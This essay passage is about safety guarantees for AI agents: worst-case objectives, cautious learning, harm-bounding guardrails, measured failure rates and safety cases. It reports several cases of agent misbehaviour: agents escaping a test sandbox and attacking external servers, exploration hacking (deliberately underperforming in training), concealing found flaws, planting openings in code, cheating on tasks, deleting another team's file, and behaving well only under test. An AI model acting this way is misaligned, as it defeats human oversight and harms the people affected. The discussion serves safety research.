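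Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer maximises a weighted average of the payoffs in the two cases. Varying the weight gives a frontier of designs, where improving one case means worsening the other. If the worst case has a weight of 5/8, the last row is optimal, with a weighted payoff of 0.5 per 18 patients. Treating 8 with unrestricted information would score −2. The weight reflects how cautious the designer is and need not be an estimate of how likely misalignment is.

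The best restrictions limit evidence in only one direction. If fewer than half of a group would benefit, the designer should allow any evidence that treatment will help but limit evidence that it will harm. If more than half would benefit, the reverse applies. The designer should also rely on the system most readily where the decision is close. With three age groups whose chances of benefiting are 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10, a designer who becomes more cautious should stop relying on the system first for the 1/10 group, then for the 7/10 group, and finally for the 4/9 group.

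Each control limits the harm if the other fails. If the restricted information reveals more than the designer thought, the misaligned payoff in the last row falls from −1 to −3, but no further if the limit of three patients holds. If that limit fails too, the system could treat all ten patients who would not benefit, for a payoff of −10. The model covers a single round of decisions with harms of a known size, so it doesn't address a system that behaves well until the stakes are high.

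*Learning to Be Cautious*, by Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), trains an agent that is unsure of the reward function to optimise for something between the average and the worst case. They train many neural networks to predict rewards, each starting from different random settings. The networks' predictions are similar in familiar situations but often differ in new ones. The method repeatedly draws N of these reward functions, finds the k under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy against their average. When k = N, this optimises for the average case, and when k = 1, a larger N moves the policy closer to the worst case. For example, if 1 per cent of the networks predict a disaster, a draw of 20 includes at least one of them about 18 per cent of the time.

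In one test, the agent received a reward of 1 for labelling a handwritten digit correctly, 0 for a mistake, and 0.25 for asking for help, which it could always do. The researchers then showed it pictures of clothing, which it had never seen. When they computed a policy for each picture separately, the cautious agent (k = 1, N = 20) asked for help 89 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent for an ordinary agent. The cautious agent still labelled nearly all familiar digits correctly. But when a single policy had to cover all the clothing pictures, it asked for help only 29 per cent of the time.

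Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best policy for the chosen k and N, provided the agent knows how its actions affect the state. But this guarantee is relative to what the networks have learned. With only 1 per cent of the training data, lowering k no longer made the agent more cautious, because the networks hadn't learned that asking for help was reliably worth 0.25. If all the networks make the same mistake about what people want, the agent has no reason to be cautious.

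### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian would say that most of this is unnecessary, because someone who can assign a probability to each objective should maximise the average value and give no special weight to the worst case, which may be extremely unlikely. A worst-case policy also has an implicit prior, which in the day-out example is a 2/3 chance that the person is a sea-lover. That figure is chosen because it makes the agent's task hardest, not because of any evidence about the person. If 90 per cent of people are walkers, always choosing the mountains achieves 95 per cent of the optimum on average, compared with 67 per cent for the worst-case policy.

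The objection to relying on a prior is that the prior is itself in doubt. Roughgarden warns that designing for an assumed distribution can produce brittle methods. An agent that believes 90 per cent of people are sea-lovers will always try the coast, expecting to secure 0.9 of the optimum on average. If only 10 per cent are sea-lovers, it secures 0.1, while the worst-case policy still secures two-thirds. A skier can correct a bad prior using records of past seasons, but an agent that never observes its reward has no such records.

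A prior over objectives also needs a common unit of value, as regret does, because multiplying one objective by ten affects the choice of policy in the same way as making it ten times as likely relative to the others. (Averaging fractions of the optimum, as here, is one way of settling it.)

But the worst-case approach also relies on judgements about probability. Leaving an objective out of the candidate set has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and the designer must leave out some objectives, such as the exact opposite of the right one, to get a useful guarantee. Both sides therefore rely on judgement, and they disagree about how much detail a designer can justify.

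An intermediate approach is to consider a range of priors. Young's *On-Line Paging against Adversarially Biased Random Inputs* describes worst-case analysis as sometimes too pessimistic and average-case analysis as sometimes too optimistic. It studies an adversary that must choose each memory request at random. If no page can have a probability of more than about 1/k, where k is the number of pages the memory holds, the best ratio for deterministic methods falls from k to the order of ln k. For a memory of 1,000 pages, the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 7, ignoring constants.

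In the day-out example, a range of priors helps only if it excludes the least favourable prior, in which two-thirds of people are sea-lovers. If a survey shows that between 50 and 90 per cent are sea-lovers, the best guaranteed average is still two-thirds. If the survey shows that at least 80 per cent are sea-lovers, always trying the coast guarantees an average of 0.8, although every walker gets nothing.

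## What does a safety case need besides a bound?

Even a tight bound, proved for an agent in a model, isn't enough for a hospital to decide whether to let the agent answer questions about drug doses. In industries where failures can kill, such as nuclear power and aviation, developers support that kind of decision with a safety case. This is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry.

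In this tradition, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Developers try to remove each source of harm and reduce the risks they can't remove, and then someone must accept the remaining risk. British regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so developers may stop only when the effort of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

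A theorem can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the hospital decides that at most one answer in 10,000 may be dangerous. A competitive ratio could be part of the argument that an assistant meets this limit, but not all of it.

### From a ratio to a probability of harm

The hospital's limit is absolute, while a ratio only compares the agent with a benchmark. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst, a disaster, is worth 0. A policy that produces each with probability 1/2 achieves half of the best possible expected value. So does a policy that always produces a mediocre outcome worth 1/2. Both have a ratio of 1/2, although the first causes a disaster half the time and the second never does.

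More generally, let p be the probability of disaster. No outcome is worth more than 1, so the policy's value is at most 1 − p. A ratio of c means that the value is at least c · OPT, and therefore

p ≤ 1 − c · OPT

If the best policy always avoids disaster, a competitive ratio of two-thirds still allows a disaster a third of the time, and the hospital would need a ratio of 0.9999. If the best policy avoids disaster with probability only 0.9, a ratio of 1 still allows a disaster one time in ten.

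Which outcome is assigned a value of zero matters here too. If doing nothing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −1,000, a competitive ratio of 1/2 limits disasters to about one in 2,000. But the guarantees for an agent that learns nothing require that no outcome has a negative value, so they don't cover this case.

A ratio on harm is more useful, but it becomes an absolute limit only when somebody knows how much harm the benchmark does.

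| Guarantee | Benchmark | Largest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| At least half the optimal value | Always achieves the best outcome | 50% |
| At least 0.99 of a mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe | Avoids it 90% of the time | 10.9% |
| At most 100 times the trusted rate of harm | Causes harm one time in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| At most 100 times the trusted rate of harm | Causes harm one time in a thousand | 1 in 10 |
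| At most 100 times the trusted rate of harm | Unknown | No limit |

### Checking the benchmark

Suppose the hospital's assistant uses best-of-100 sampling, which makes any answer at most 100 times as likely as under the reference model. To meet the limit of one in 10,000, the reference model must give dangerous answers less than once in a million. To confirm such a rate with 95 per cent confidence, experts would have to check about three million answers and find none dangerous, which would take 50,000 hours at a minute per answer.

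The experts could instead check answers from the assistant itself. Checking about 30,000 answers would take 500 hours and, if all were harmless, would support the same limit with the same confidence. A bound with a factor of 100 therefore needs 100 times as much evidence as a direct test of the finished system.

The bound still has two advantages. It holds for any reward model, so if the developers replace the reward model more than 100 times, checking the reference model once takes less work than testing every new version. If the benchmark is human behaviour, the hospital may also already have decades of records of it. Both methods assume that the checked questions resemble the ones staff will ask, and that experts can recognise a dangerous answer.

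### Checking the model of the environment

People can often measure the probabilities in an environment model. In the day-out example, the agent assumes that the coast road is open 80 per cent of the time. If the road is open on 80 of 100 recorded days, the true figure could plausibly be from 72 to 88 per cent. At 88 per cent, the agent's policy achieves 0.64 of the sea-lover's optimum instead of 0.67, so this error weakens the guarantee only slightly.

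A missing possibility is much more serious. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) discusses an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran agents on hacking tasks inside an isolated environment with production safeguards switched off. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolation, but the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities to get out through the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on dozens of its servers. Any guarantee that assumed the agents could act only inside the test environment would have been worthless.

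Kang and Kim explain why more testing can't rule out such failures completely. One working exploit proves that a program is unsafe, but no finite number of passed tests proves that it has no exploit, because that claim covers infinitely many cases. They prove that any automated search that gives up after a set number of attempts will miss the exploits in infinitely many unsafe programs, even if an AI system trained on every known exploit chooses what to try. Only a proof can establish that a program has no exploit, and they argue that even a proof moves the remaining risk elsewhere instead of eliminating it.

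The hospital's claim is weaker because it allows one dangerous answer in 10,000. Random sampling can support a claim about frequency if the sample represents the intended use, but not when an adversary is looking for the exceptions.

### Checking the candidate set

Nobody can confirm that the candidate set contains the true objective, but people can sometimes show that it doesn't by asking about two plans that every candidate ranks in the same order. The sea-lover and the walker would both rather go to the mountains than stay at home. The traveller with altitude sickness would rather stay at home, so one question about those two plans would have shown that the set was incomplete.

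Even if the answers agree with the candidates, the true objective may differ on something nobody asked about. Surveys can't randomly sample the concerns that people haven't thought of, so the candidate set is the hardest premise to support with evidence. Quantilizers and agents that copy a mentor largely avoid this premise by relying instead on a safe benchmark, which people can at least partly check.

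### The system that people deploy

The bound for best-of-100 holds as long as the software draws at most 100 answers, all from the reference model that the experts checked. An engineer can confirm both conditions by inspecting the code. If a later update raises the number of answers to 1,000, the bound rises from one dangerous answer in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and the safety case no longer supports the hospital's limit.

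It is much harder to show that training has produced the policy a theorem describes. Training can miss the minimax-regret policy because regret is hard to estimate, and it could also fail because the agent resists it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* covers exploration hacking, in which an agent deliberately avoids its best answers during training so that training doesn't change its behaviour. AISI points out that this could lead to harm even if every policy that earns the highest reward is safe, because the agent never reaches such a policy.

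A system trained to find flaws in another system's arguments might find one and not report it. AISI suggests freezing one of the two systems and training the other further against it. If the frozen system's reward barely falls, that is evidence it wasn't holding back. Researchers can also deliberately train agents to misbehave and test whether their methods detect or correct the misbehavior, although success with these agents may not carry over to agents that learned to misbehave in some other way.

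The agenda also considers tasks with many correct solutions, where a coding agent could pass every test while always choosing solutions that leave an opening for a later attack. AISI seeks training methods that force the agent to choose at random with respect to any such hidden aim. One candidate is a KL penalty, but on its own it would not rule out the worst case. AISI presents all of these as open problems, and notes that research on supervising highly capable systems typically seeks guarantees for settings where a single failure isn't catastrophic.

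### Blocking actions that might cause harm

Another approach is to bound the probability of harm directly, without a benchmark. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that bounds this probability for each action just before the agent would take it, and blocks the action if the bound exceeds a threshold.

The guardrail considers many theories of how the world works. It updates the probability of each as data arrive, then looks for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. To do this, it multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the largest product. Suppose there are three theories about a proposed action:

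| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm under the theory | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The guardrail picks B and sets the bound at 20 per cent. With a threshold of 5 per cent, it blocks the action. A guardrail that used the average over all three theories, 2.8 per cent, would have allowed it.

To see when the bound holds, write P for a theory's probability and h for the chance of harm under it. The chosen theory has the largest product, so P(true) · h(true) ≤ P(chosen) · h(chosen), which gives

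h(true) ≤ h(chosen) · P(chosen) / P(true)

The bound holds once the data have made the true theory the most probable one, because the last fraction is then at most 1. Until then it can fail. In the example, if C is true, the real chance of harm is 90 per cent, not 20.

Bengio and colleagues prove that this point eventually comes if the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the true theory starts with a probability above zero. They don't show how much data it takes. They also study data that are not independent, because an agent's actions usually affect what it observes. Their bounds generally hold only with some probability, and raising that probability makes them looser.

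The guardrail requires the true theory to start with some probability, which is the candidate-set premise again. It is also less reliable for harms that nobody observes. If two theories predict the same observations but disagree about whether an action is harmful, data never change their relative probabilities. (The proof excludes this case by assuming that all theories predict different observations.) How well the guardrail protects people then depends on the initial probabilities. If the true theory starts with a tenth of the other's probability, the real chance of harm can be almost ten times the bound, for example 49 per cent when the bound is 5 per cent.

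Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists six difficulties, two of which directly threaten the guarantee. First, somebody has to translate a safety rule from ordinary language into an event whose probability the guardrail can estimate. Second, a learned estimator will make mistakes, and the agent proposing the actions may learn to exploit them.

The other four concern whether the method would be practical. The bound must not be so cautious that it blocks nearly everything. The guardrail also needs fast ways to estimate the theories' probabilities and to find a cautious theory for each action. It probably has to work with partial theories, because complete ones would be too large. The experiments so far cover only toy problems small enough for exact calculation. Bengio expects the estimates to improve with more computing power, which would let safety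 increase along with capability.

If this worked, the hospital would have the kind of number it needs, but a threshold for each answer would still have to allow for risks that compound over many answers. Blocking an answer, like abstaining, can be unsafe, for example if a nurse urgently needs to know a dose.

### Measured failure rates

Developers can also measure how often a finished system misbehaves. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. It reports the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example in which an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team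 was still using.

Unlike a theorem, these figures concern the actual systems, but an average over chosen scenarios doesn't bound the worst case. With an average of 0.8 per cent, the agent could be cheating in one run in five in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. With an average of 8 per cent, it could be cheating every time in two scenarios. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If the agent cheats in none of those five runs, its true cheating rate on that variant could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

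The true rates may also be higher because detectors miss cases. AISI used an automated monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations and treats the results as lower-bound estimates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly says its figures reflect what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

A high rate of misbehaviour in tests is more informative than a low one. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such a model is likely to be a bigger problem when more is at stake. But an agent that behaves well on small tasks may still misbehave on important ones. Bengio calls such tests spot checks, and warns that a system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents systems from training on them but doesn't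 stop a system from noticing that it is being tested.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases for their most capable systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage this and consider using safety cases to assess compliance with future regulation. Feakins and colleagues object that much of this work focuses on release, when developers argue that a system is safe because they have found nothing wrong with it. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes don't crash. They think a safety case should begin with the design and continue until the system is retired.

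OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

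OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) relies on several layers of protection: alignment, isolated environments, safeguards that block harmful behaviour, and monitoring. A safety case would also have to show that these layers don't fail together. Suppose a safeguard and a monitor each miss one dangerous action in 100. If their failures are independent, one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past both, but if they miss the same actions, one in 100 still does.

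Companies also have an interest in reaching a favourable conclusion. OpenAI has started to let outside organisations assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. They could check whether the deployed system matches the one in the safety case, which outsiders usually can't do. If they find a mismatch, somebody still needs the authority to stop the system's use.
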